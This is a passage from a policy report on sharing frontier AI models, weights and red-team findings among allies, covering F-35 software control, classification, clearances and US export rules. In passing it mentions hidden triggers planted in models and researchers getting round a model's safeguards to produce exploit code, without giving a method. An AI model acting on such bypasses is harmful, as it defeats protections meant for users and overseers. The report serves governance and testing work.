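In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, threatened to cancel a $21 billion order for 150 of the aircraft unless Britain got full access to their computer codes, according to The Washington Times (2006). The newspaper said that without access the aircraft would effectively remain under American control and "could be 'switched off' without warning". Britain also wanted to be able to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience, according to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty*.

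That May, Bush and Blair agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft and so retain "operational sovereignty" over it (*Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair*, 2006). The statement didn't mention source code, and the two leaders were still working out the details.

The US reopened the question in 2009. It would not release the source code to anyone, according to a report to Congress cited in *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010). Instead, a central facility would change the software and send new versions to everyone who flew the aircraft. Britain's defence ministry responded that it had the data it needed "at this stage of the programme". Moore and colleagues warned that other countries would ask how the US would treat them if it treated its closest ally this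 way.

The allies did get control over their mission data files. These help an F-35 to recognise, locate and counter radars and other threats in a particular area, and crews load them from a portable hard drive before a flight. Britain and Australia prepare theirs at a shared laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The two countries split the cost equally, and the laboratory opened in February 2020, according to AIN's *UK-Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). This was almost 14 years after the joint statement.

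Canada was an original partner in the laboratory but dropped out while it reconsidered which fighter to buy. Its first two officers have since joined, and it plans to send more than 20 people in all, according to King in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team*. A witness told the UK Parliament that Britain and Australia can modify their mission data significantly more than Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, which have a separate laboratory.

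Keeping the source code in the US gives spies fewer places to steal it from, but it also limits what allies can check. Janes reports that staff at the Florida laboratory develop, verify and validate mission data. They can check whether a file correctly describes an enemy radar, but without the source code they can't fully inspect the software that uses the file.

This leaves Britain partly reliant on assurances. In December 2025 a defence minister told Parliament that Britain could operate its F-35s when and where it chose (Pollard, 2025, *F-35 Aircraft*). Another minister referred to this answer when asked about reports of an American "kill switch" (Coaker, 2026, *F-35 Aircraft*). The air power researcher Sophy Antrobus is less concerned about deliberate interference than about the aircraft's enormous digital complexity, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Experts warn UK faces software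 dependency risks with F-35s*. An AI model raises both concerns, because someone could plant a hidden trigger during training and even the developer can't fully explain how the model works.

The laboratory also keeps Britain and Australia dependent on the US. They bring sensitive knowledge of enemy radars to an American base, where Lockheed Martin supports the laboratory under a US Navy contract worth up to $213.3 million, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*. They have to compete for upgrades with the US, a much larger customer. Antrobus warned that Britain's smaller orders could weaken its influence, and that American priorities push it "further down the pile".

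### Where the comparisons fail

The F-35 arrangement relies on the difference between running software and altering it. Engineers write source code, which a program converts into instructions for the aircraft's computers. The US can deliver the instructions and keep the source code, which makes the software very hard for buyers to change. Weights are different, because anyone who can copy the file needed to run a model can also retrain it. To let an ally run a model without being able to alter it, the developer would have to seal the weights inside hardware the ally couldn't open.

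The owner of a warhead design or a fighter can also keep some control by restricting materials or parts. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon, and an F-35 soon needs spare parts. Running a model's weights takes only computers, which are on general sale.

AI models go out of date quickly, so a stolen one loses value as better ones appear, whereas a warhead design from 1958 still describes a working bomb. This helps the developer's business more than it helps public safety, because a model that could assist with a biological weapon last year can still do so today.

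Such rapid change is a problem for negotiators. If an AI agreement took as long as the F-35 laboratory, the model it covered would have been obsolete for more than a decade by the time it was signed. The 1950s revision of UKUSA suggests a solution. By 1956, much of the agreement's detail was out of date, so officials from the NSA and GCHQ proposed separating policy from technical matters. The two countries' governing boards would approve the policy, and the agencies' directors would settle technical questions by letter and signal. Similarly, ministers could agree on who may see a model and for what purpose, and leave the list of models, test methods and security settings to the testing institutes.

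Company ownership is harder to deal with. The UKUSA revision recognised private rights only in a small way. An agency that received a device or technique might have to pay royalties, even if the agency that supplied it could use it for free. With the F-35, the US government was the largest customer as well as the regulator, so it could make promises about Lockheed Martin's product. An AI developer may earn most of its money from other customers, and it has less reason to accept terms it didn't negotiate.

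An agreement to share weights would therefore need a contract with the developer that has the same rules on retraining, onward sharing and deletion. Otherwise the agreement might allow C to retrain a model when the developer's licence forbids it.

### Proposals for an AI coalition

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, proposes a small coalition for AI defence, built on the partnership between the American and British testing institutes. Its members would study what hostile states could do with the most advanced models and develop countermeasures. This work would sometimes involve training models specifically for their capacity to do harm.

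The essay argues against automatically inviting all of the Five Eyes, since that partnership grew out of the needs of signals intelligence, but treats it as a useful example of how countries build trust across borders. It also argues that it is too early to copy nuclear agreements that formally separate countries with the technology from those without it, partly because companies still control the most advanced AI.

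They recommend an intermediary that can operate in several countries, protect each company's secrets from competitors and stay independent of regulators. They also see advantages in leaving civilian institutes in charge, because they expect national security habits and arms export rules to obstruct work across borders. None of the three older agreements has such an intermediary. One could help with the ownership problem, because a company might give a trusted tester access that it would refuse to a foreign defence ministry.

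The plan depends on the US treating its testing institute as a coalition partner. When the essay appeared in December 2024, the American and British institutes had recently begun testing models together. But in September 2026 the US delayed UK AISI's early access to new American models. A treaty might not have prevented the delay, but it could have required the US to give notice and a reason, as UKUSA did for withheld methods.

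Zelikow and colleagues also discuss a wider suppliers' group without endorsing it. In one version, the leading AI countries would share the benefits of safe systems with states that accepted safeguards on their own AI work, and export controls on hardware might enforce the bargain. The group would include more countries than the small coalition, but most of them would receive a service without taking part in the most sensitive testing.

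Britain also plans to work on AI security with other "middle powers". Such a group could share the results of its own tests without waiting for American approval, unless the results contained American secrets or contract terms restricted sharing. It would still depend on American companies for access to most of the leading models, so it could add to an agreement with the US but not replace one.

### Which terms suit which exchange

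| What the allies share | Terms worth copying | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and red-team findings | UKUSA's routine exchange, raw records and notice of anything withheld | Advance consent to tell the developer; freedom for each ally to share its own results |
| Study of a model's internals | The Mutual Defence Agreement's expert working groups and lasting secrecy | The developer as a party; a deadline for deciding on requests |
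| Adaptation to an ally's secret data | The F-35 programme's shared laboratory | Ally's control of its data and retrained versions; guaranteed dates for updates |
| A full copy of the weights | The Mutual Defence Agreement's bar on onward sharing | A matching contract with the developer; a duty to delete; rules on retraining |

In the invented example, B wants to know whether criminals could attack its ports using A's model. UKUSA's terms for sharing findings would meet most of that need, and a working group could investigate anything that B's own testers couldn't explain. These terms would also be the easiest to negotiate, because A's developer would keep its weights.

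C's case is harder because its ships have no outside connection. C could take its intercepted messages to a laboratory in A and retrain the model there, much as Britain prepares mission data in Florida. Instead of a whole new model, the laboratory could produce an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. But the ships would need those weights on board as well, so although the laboratory would give C a safer place to adapt the model, C would still have to negotiate for a full copy.

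C would also have to check where its messages came from. If some came from allies under terms like UKUSA's, C would need those allies' consent before letting a commercial developer's staff handle the messages, even inside a secure laboratory.

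## Classifying the material and clearing the people

Before country C lets anyone work with its intercepted messages, or with a model trained on them, its officials must first decide whether the material belongs to a government or a company. If a government controls it, they must then decide whether it needs classifying and at what level. Finally, they must decide which allies may receive it and who in those countries may read it. American rules matter most because most of the models are American, but each ally has its own rules, and one tester may have to satisfy several countries at once.

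### A company's secret or a government's

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main American rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A developer's weights normally meet none of these conditions. The company protects them as a trade secret, with contracts, passwords and lawsuits.

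Whether the government can classify a test result usually depends on who produced it. If CAISI's staff find a weakness in a model, the government may classify the finding. If the developer's own team found the same weakness first, its report is company property and the government usually can't classify it. A government tester could then face prosecution for revealing something that the company was free to publish.

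A company working under a government contract, licence or grant must also protect any material it produces that it believes needs classifying, and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the decision about a result could take four times as long as the test.

A commercial model on a government machine is harder to classify, because a government can hold a file without controlling who may see it. In practice, security staff generally treat a storage drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified computer, until a reviewer decides otherwise. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos therefore probably can't go back to OpenAI, even though the company has the same weights on its ordinary servers.

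Officials may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, so they can't mark a flaw as secret merely to protect the developer's sales. The developer will want a separate confidentiality contract for unclassified weights, because an ally's promise to protect American classified information doesn't cover them.

### Whether to classify, and how highly

Government information must also fit one of eight subjects before an official can classify it, including weapons systems, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security. These subjects would easily cover a finding that a model can write attack code for a naval base's power supply, but not a finding that it gives rude answers.

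The official then has to identify or describe the damage a leak would do. The US has three levels: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies.

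These rules formally favour openness, but some important results will be classified from the start. Section 3 of the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, with the NSA among the agencies involved. An ally that wants those measurements will need an American disclosure decision, even if its citizens can buy the model.

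Officials must also decide when the classification ends. Under the 2009 White House order, they name a date or an event. If they can't, the default is ten years, which they may extend to 25. Most red-team findings stop being useful long before ten years have passed. A better choice for AI would be an event, such as the developer's confirmation that every host has installed the fix.

American officials must presume that leaking foreign government information would damage national security, and they must protect it at least as well as the government that supplied it requires. B can therefore send a finding to the US in confidence without arguing that it is sensitive. However, an unremarkable result may end up as tightly restricted as an alarming one.

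### When harmless questions become a secret

A set of test questions can be classified even if every question in it is public. American officials may classify such a compilation, however large, only if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't reveal and that meets the usual standards for classification.

Suppose B writes 200 questions to find out whether a model could help criminals attack its ports. One concerns the software in a common type of crane, another the maker of a lock gate, and a third the backup power for a harbour radio. Anyone could find each fact in a brochure or a planning application. Read together in the right order, the questions describe how to close B's main naval port for a week.

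The answers can have the same effect. A table of which steps the model completed would show an attacker where the model helps and where a human expert must take over. B might reasonably leave the individual questions unclassified, mark the complete set Secret, and mark the set with its scores Top Secret.

If B and C each send 100 unclassified questions to a shared library for joint testing, the merged file could reveal something that neither set did alone. The engineer who merges them may have no clearance and may not realise that anything has changed. Someone with authority to classify should review the two sets together before the engineer merges them, because restricting the file later won't undo what testers have already learned from it.

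### Nuclear information

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for them, and the use of such material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category. Unlike other information, a new bomb design is secret from the moment someone writes it down, without an official having to classify it, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

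The government doesn't have to own the information either. In 1979 it obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the law could constitutionally apply to a private citizen's own work.

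An AI model could put its developer in the journalist's position. If a company's testers ask a model to design a warhead, they probably can't tell whether the answer is right. If it is, they may have Restricted Data on an ordinary company server. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge therefore requires specialists from the US Department of Energy, which runs its own clearances for this material. The 1954 Act has no provision for a file of weights that can generate a secret without containing it in readable form. If the Act is read broadly, a commercial model with millions of customers could itself be Restricted Data.

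Allies need a specific legal agreement to receive Restricted Data. Britain has the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. NATO members have a separate agreement on atomic information, and information shared under it carries the extra marking ATOMAL. If B has neither agreement, its testers can't read the nuclear part of a joint evaluation, however high their clearances.

### Which allies may receive it

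American officials add release markings to the classification level. NOFORN means that no foreign government or foreign national may have the information. REL TO is followed by a list of countries that may receive it, so "SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" marks a Secret document that Australia and Britain can receive. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means that the originator must approve using the information in a new document as well as sharing it onward.

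When a report combines several sources, only countries on every source's release list may receive the whole report. If one paragraph is releasable to Australia and Britain, and another to Britain and Canada, Britain is the only ally that may receive both. If any paragraph is marked NOFORN, no ally may receive the whole report until someone removes that paragraph.

A release marking records an earlier disclosure decision. For classified military information, that decision follows the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which DSCA's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information* describes as a set of criteria, limits and release arrangements for US departments. The policy divides military information into eight categories and sets a maximum classification level in each for most foreign governments. An ally might be eligible for Secret information on training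 but only Confidential information on research. Anything above that level needs an exception from an interagency committee.

The categories suit physical equipment, such as tanks, better than language models. An evaluation of a model that plans air strikes could count as information about equipment, applied research or military intelligence, and the same ally may have a different disclosure limit for each. Intelligence that belongs to the spy agencies follows separate disclosure rules. One joint test could therefore need two or three decisions from different offices.

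An ally isn't entitled to material just because it falls within the limit. AcqNotes' *Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter*, a guide for American defence buyers, lists four basic conditions: disclosure must fit US foreign policy and security aims, the recipient must give security assurances, the US must release only what the purpose requires, and the benefit to the US must at least equal the value of what it discloses. United States Forces Japan similarly instructs its staff to share classified military information only when there is "a clearly defined advantage to the United States". This favours an ally with expertise to trade, as with nuclear weapons.

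Foreign disclosure officers handle the day-to-day work. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* says they can approve some releases themselves but have to consult another organisation on others, and it advises commands to involve them as soon as planning includes foreigners. For a joint AI test, that means before anyone writes the questions. The officer may be working from a letter that sets out what a programme can share. AcqNotes says foreign nationals are not allowed to see that letter. B's negotiators could therefore spend months asking for something the American side has no authority to give.

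A country usually also needs a general security agreement with the US, which sets out how each will protect the other's secrets. Japan signed one in 2007. These agreements make exchange possible without obliging either side to release anything. NATO makes similar arrangements with countries outside the alliance. The most recent is a framework agreed with Moldova on 19 November 2026 to protect the classified information they exchange (NATO, 2026).

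NATO has four classification levels of its own: Cosmic Top Secret, NATO Secret, NATO Confidential and NATO Restricted. Under NATO's security policy, all members accept common minimum standards, and nobody may downgrade an item or pass it outside the alliance without the originator's consent. National levels don't fully match NATO's. The US has no Restricted level, and Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, so British staff generally have to protect an ally's Confidential report as if it were Secret.

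An originator can also avoid NATO channels. Readers in any of the 32 member countries could receive a finding marked NATO Secret if their work requires it, so an American official who wants to share a finding only with Britain and Norway will probably send it to them directly. The other members may never learn that it exists.

### A model trained on several allies' secrets

These rules are written for documents with separate paragraphs, but a model's weights have no equivalent parts. For example, A and B might agree to let C fine-tune a model on classified data from all three.

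| Source | Level | Countries that may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| A's radar recordings | Secret | A, B, C |
| B's intercepted messages | Top Secret | B, C |
| C's ship logs | Secret | A, B, C |
| The fine-tuned weights, if they inherit every restriction | Top Secret | B, C |

If the weights inherit every restriction, A may not receive them, even though a company in A built the original model and A's recordings were used to make the new one. The developer's engineers are in A, so they couldn't inspect the model if it began to misbehave. The developer might still own much of it under the licence.

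Whether model weights inherit their sources' markings is open to argument. Under the American rules on derivative classification, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings into the new document, list the sources and keep the longest period of secrecy among them. The 2009 White House order has no special rule for model weights, so the answer depends on whether training a model on classified information counts as reproducing, extracting or summarising it.

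Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and repeat them to someone who asks in the right way, and testers who fail to extract a passage can't prove that nobody ever will. The argument against a model inheriting the classification of its training data is that a model trained on thousands of radar recordings may keep only general patterns, much as an analyst learns from years of secret work without being classified. But the analyst has signed a secrecy agreement, and a thief can copy a model onto a drive.

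The cautious course is to give the weights the highest classification and the shortest release list of any of their training data until an authorised reviewer decides otherwise. The reviewer would need evidence from attempts to extract that data from the weights, and probably the consent of every contributor.

The new model also has no single originator. C created the file and would normally choose its marking, which makes C the originator of the weights. A and B remain the originators of their data. If traces of that data survive in the weights, C needs permission from A and B before giving the model to anyone else. The developer's ownership of the original model is a commercial right and does not give the developer access to B's messages.

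Shared control gets slower as the number of contributors grows. If all 32 NATO members supplied data and each had a 98 per cent chance of approving a release within a month, the chance that all 32 would approve it in time would be 0.98³², or about 52 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, but in practice one member's objection might encourage others.

A contributor may also withdraw permission to use its data. Nobody can reliably remove B's messages from a set of weights the way an editor can delete B's paragraph from a report. The dependable remedy is to retrain the original model without them, so C should keep an untouched copy of that model and a record of which data went into each version.

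C could reduce the problem by training a separate adapter on each ally's data and leaving the original weights unchanged. If B withdrew, C would delete B's adapter, a small file. But separately trained adapters may work badly together, and merging them would recreate the mixture C was trying to avoid.

Another option is to keep the secrets out of the weights. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, NATO's AIDA assistant runs on the alliance's classified network, answers questions by searching hundreds of thousands of files with different classifications, and cites its sources. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the documents separate from the model. A host can check a user's permissions before the search, mark the answer according to the files it draws on, and remove a file when its owner objects. But an answer drawn from several files can still reveal a connection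 that no single file shows. Retrieval also works better for looking up facts than for teaching a model a new skill, and C would probably want skills such as recognising a faint radar signal at sea.

For that kind of work, A, B and C should agree before training starts who will mark the weights, who may inspect them and how long each contributor has to answer a request. Once the data are mixed, the ally with the strictest rules has little reason to compromise.

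### Who may read it

Citizens of a country on the release list may read the material only if they have the right clearance and a need to know, meaning that their job requires the information. Allies vet people in different ways.

| System | Who does the vetting | Nationality | Main difficulty for AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | US government | Citizens, with rare exceptions | Many AI specialists are foreign |
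| UK | British government | No general bar on foreigners, but many posts are reserved | Vetting usually requires years of residence in Britain |
| NATO | Each person's own government | Normally citizens of member states | Standards and waiting times vary by country |
| Japan, 2025 scheme | Japanese government, with the person's consent | Vetting includes family members' nationalities | Covers only certain economic security information |

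Britain's Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and its more intrusive Developed Vetting allows regular access to Top Secret. Applicants usually need about five years' residence for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. In both Britain and the US, an employer or government department has to sponsor applicants, which excludes university researchers whose skills are needed unexpectedly.

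Japan's scheme is the newest of the four. A state secrets law, in force since 2014, mainly involved officials and defence contractors. A second law took effect in May 2025 and extended vetting to more people in private companies. It covers sensitive information about critical infrastructure and supply chains, at roughly the level other countries call Confidential. Vetting includes checks on criminal records, debts, drug and alcohol use, mental health and links to espionage or terrorism, and a favourable result can last ten years. A Japanese engineer cleared under the newer law could probably help test whether a model can attack a power grid, but would need a separate assessment under the older law for a test involving missile designs.

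Allies issue their own clearances and generally recognise each other's vetting. When a British tester visits an American laboratory, the British government confirms the tester's clearance and the Americans decide whether to accept it for that visit. They check the release list and the tester's need to know separately. Access to the most closely guarded intelligence requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance.

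Allies treat dual nationals less uniformly. A second citizenship doesn't by itself disqualify an American from getting a clearance, though investigators will look at the person's ties to the other country. Australia uses the marking AUSTEO to reserve some material for its own citizens, including dual nationals. A dual national who satisfies one ally may still worry another, and deemed-export rules can make the second citizenship an issue again.

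Release markings are harder to apply to third-country staff. If a Canadian with a British clearance works for UK AISI, a report marked for release to the US and Britain isn't releasable to them, because the clearance doesn't change their nationality. The institute would normally have to ask the Americans for permission or withhold the report from that employee. Australia partly solves this with another marking, AGAO, under which its defence and intelligence agencies can show some national material to cleared foreigners on secondment. A similar marking for joint test teams would avoid many requests for permission.

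A US agency can also grant limited access to a foreign specialist if it has a compelling need for that person's expertise. The access covers only information that the US could release to the specialist's country, and it can't extend to Top Secret. Investigators must also be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life. This might work for a Dutch expert on hidden triggers, but it wouldn't help an equally good one whose country has no security agreement with the US.

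Specialists without clearances can still contribute by writing a testing tool that cleared staff run on the secret material, or by working on an imitation of the task with invented details. Neither is as good as watching the model fail, because the specialists can't see unexpected answers that would have helped them decide what to ask next.

### From sixty testers to seven

A joint test can lose most of its staff before it begins. Suppose countries A, B and C have 60 testers between them, and the test material is releasable only to A and B. Excluding C's staff and the third-country nationals in the other two teams leaves 30 people. If 60 per cent of them have the right clearance, 18 remain. If 40 per cent of those 18 have the expertise the test needs, about seven remain.

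We can estimate the loss from this by assuming that 40 per cent of every group has the expertise, and that each expert has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of n experts finds it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Rule | Experts available | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All restrictions apply | 7 | 30% |
| Every tester of an accepted nationality has a clearance | 12 | 46% |
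| All nationalities accepted, with 60% cleared | 14 | 51% |
| No restrictions | 24 | 71% |

Clearing the remaining 12 testers from A and B would add about five experts and wouldn't require any ally to change its release rules. This might be the easiest improvement, provided vetting starts months before the test. Adding C to the release list would help more but would require a foreign disclosure decision.

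The assumed share of cleared testers with the right skills may be too high. Career officials are more likely to have clearances, while the best people at attacking AI models may be young, foreign or employed by a company. If only 20 per cent of the 18 cleared testers had the right skills, about four would qualify and the chance of finding the flaw would fall to 19 per cent. Even seven is a small team for a test that covers biology, hacking and the model's internals, because each subject would have only two or three people and no one to check their work.

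The figures also show why the classification level is worth debating at the start. If B leaves most of its port questions unclassified and classifies only the complete set and the details of the naval port, all 24 experts can work on most of the test, and the seven with clearance can concentrate on the parts that require it.

### Complaints from NATO, and the case for strict rules

Senior NATO officers complained in 2026 that security rules were holding back the alliance's use of AI. In May, Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, spoke at a conference in Colorado about intelligence from satellite images and maps. Commercial data reached NATO's systems "mostly through exceptions and workarounds, not designed pathways", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026). Intelligence also had to cross 32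 national classification systems before reaching a commander.

Lynch gave a hypothetical case in which two members analyse images with their own AI models and send a commander contradictory reports. To choose between them, the commander would need to know how each country trained its model and how reliable the model is, but each country may have classified those details. A rule that lets countries share a conclusion without the evidence behind it can leave the commander worse informed than a single report would.

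Accounts of his remedy differ. Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, reported that he wanted one common AI model and interface, but Breaking Defense quoted him asking for "common AI model documentation" and common interfaces. The direct quotation is probably more reliable. It also describes a much easier task, because thirty-two countries could describe their models in the same format without sharing the weights.

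Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, made a broader complaint in November that outdated security policies limited allies' ability to share classified information and so hindered NATO's use of AI, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), which cited Rapporteur, a newsletter from the European news outlet Euractiv. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in NATO's difficulties, and its short account gives no example of an exchange the rules blocked. Lynch's speech makes the complaint more credible, though he was talking about intelligence products, not model weights or red-team findings.

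NATO's revised AI strategy calls for testing across the alliance through centres affiliated with DIANA, its programme for new defence technology. More test centres would mean more staff to clear and more national rules to reconcile. For intelligence, the Atlantic Council favours shared networks that leave each ally in control of its own data. Such networks could remove some technical obstacles, but someone would still have to decide who may see what.

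There is a good case for keeping the rules strict. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that classification aims to make it less likely that people or foreign states will obtain government information and use it to do harm. That aim clearly covers a working method for defeating a military model's safeguards, since a leak by one ally could harm another ally's forces.

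Strict handling can also increase sharing, as it did under UKUSA. If NATO dropped originator control to speed up AI work, members with the best intelligence might contribute less of it. The loss would be hard to see, since nobody outside those countries would know what they had held back.

Much of what Lynch asked for would not change the level of protection. Wentling reports that his list included classification guides and releasability rules, which are decisions made in advance. American agencies with the power to classify already have to write classification guides, so that staff can mark routine material without asking a senior official each time. A, B and C could write a guide for B's port test before it starts.

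| Item | Marking in the guide | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and test dates | Unclassified | A, B, C and the developer |
| Individual questions based on public facts | Unclassified | A, B, C and the developer |
| Complete question set | Secret | A and B |
| Working method for defeating the safeguards | Secret | A, B, C and the developer's cleared security staff |
| Results for the naval port | Top Secret | B only |

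The guide would settle most cases in minutes, but it might not cover an unexpected result, such as the model finding a way into the port that B's engineers had never considered. A, B and C should therefore also name an official who can decide how to classify such a result within a day or two, because the 30 days that American rules allow could outlast the team's access to the model.

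## Getting export permission

Even after A, B and C have agreed how to classify everything in a joint test, A's developer may need a licence before it can send any of it abroad. In the US, this depends on two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover ordinary commercial products and "dual-use" ones (civilian products with military uses). The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data and services. A commercial AI model normally falls under the EAR, but a version adapted for a weapon may fall under ITAR, which is much stricter.

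### What counts as an export

Sending a file to Britain is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the US also counts as one, called a deemed export. The EAR treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. ITAR counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. A tester who gave up Russian citizenship to become British is British under the EAR, but both British and Russian under ITAR. Neither rule applies to American citizens or permanent residents, whatever other passports they hold.

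American export law also applies to an item after it leaves the United States. If B passes American weights on to C, that is a re-export, and B may need American permission. A foreign product with a small share of controlled American content is usually not subject to the EAR. ITAR has no minimum share, so a single piece of American technical data can bring a whole foreign product under State Department control.

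Under both sets of rules, sending or storing unclassified material abroad isn't an export if the material is encrypted from end to end, no third party can decrypt it and it isn't stored in certain countries, such as China or Russia. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights on a machine in B without exporting them. The export would happen when the developer gave someone in B the key.

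### The questions in order

An exporter can work through seven questions.

1. **Is the material already public?** The EAR mostly doesn't apply to published research or to weights that anyone may download. Posting ITAR data online without permission doesn't release it from ITAR.
2. **Is it on the State Department's munitions list?** If so, ITAR applies and the EAR doesn't. The list includes a category for classified items that don't appear elsewhere on it, so a secret version of a commercial model could be a defence item.
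3. **If not, does the Commerce Department's control list describe it?** Each entry on that list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Anything under the EAR without an entry is "EAR99" and can go to most countries without a licence.
4. **Will anyone export it?** The exporter has to consider deemed exports and re-exports as well as shipments.
5. **Who will receive it, and what for?** Even an EAR99 item needs a licence if the recipient is under sanctions, if the item is for certain weapons or military intelligence uses, or if BIS has told the company that it needs one.
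6. **Does an exemption apply?** If not, the exporter has to apply for a licence and wait.
7. **May the recipient pass it on?** The answer should be in the contract before the first transfer.

The closed weights of an ordinary commercial model are now probably EAR99, because the Commerce list has no entry for them. Notes on the model's architecture are likely EAR99 too. A document explaining how to fit the model to a missile's guidance system would be technical data under ITAR. An American engineer who helps a foreign navy do such work may also be providing a "defence service", which needs State Department approval even if all the information involved is public.

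Whether test results need export permission depends on their content. A table of scores rarely includes information on how to make or use a controlled item. But if testers got a model to explain how to make a listed toxin, the transcript could itself be controlled technology. The EAR also controls some tools and know-how for breaking into computers, with an exception for sharing technology to repair a vulnerability or respond to an attack. That exception should cover many red-team findings that a developer sends to an ally for repair. If an American agency such as CAISI sends the finding, exemptions for government transfers may apply, but officials still need a foreign disclosure decision for anything classified.

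Until June 2026, most companies assumed that remote access to a model wasn't an export at all.

### The 2025 rule on weights

The US once had a specific export control on model weights. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

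A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. The model in the invented example has about a trillion weights, so it would have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations at about 17 trillion tokens (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²)). Computing is convenient for regulators because it's fairly easy to count, but it's a poor guide to whether a model can help someone attack a port.

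The rule divided countries into three tiers. Those in the first were exempt from licensing, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, including China, could expect refusal, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The first tier included 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Australia and Canada. Poland and Portugal were in the second tier despite belonging to NATO.

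On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, although some later commentary treats the announcement as the end of the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress's audit office decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS had not sent this one.

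BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In December 2026 a developer could therefore send most closed weights to an ally without a licence, unless another control entry, a restriction on the user or an individual order prevented it. An individual order had greatly affected Anthropic five months before the formal repeal.

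### June 2026: eighteen days of export controls

The executive order of 2 June set up the classified benchmarks and the voluntary preview for US agencies, and put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models were "covered frontier models". The preview could last up to 30 days, and developers could work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get access next. The White House stated in the order that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

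A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

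At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the US, could use either model. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

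The directive imposed the same licence requirement on allies and adversaries. UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, but its British staff now needed a licence. The shutdown lasted 12 working days, more than half the minimum time that the European Union's code of practice recommends for most evaluations.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, though Fable stayed offline. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. It described these as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter relaxing the controls, which expressly covered deemed exports. A Canadian engineer at one of the listed organisations could therefore use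 Mythos again, but one working for the Canadian government presumably could not.

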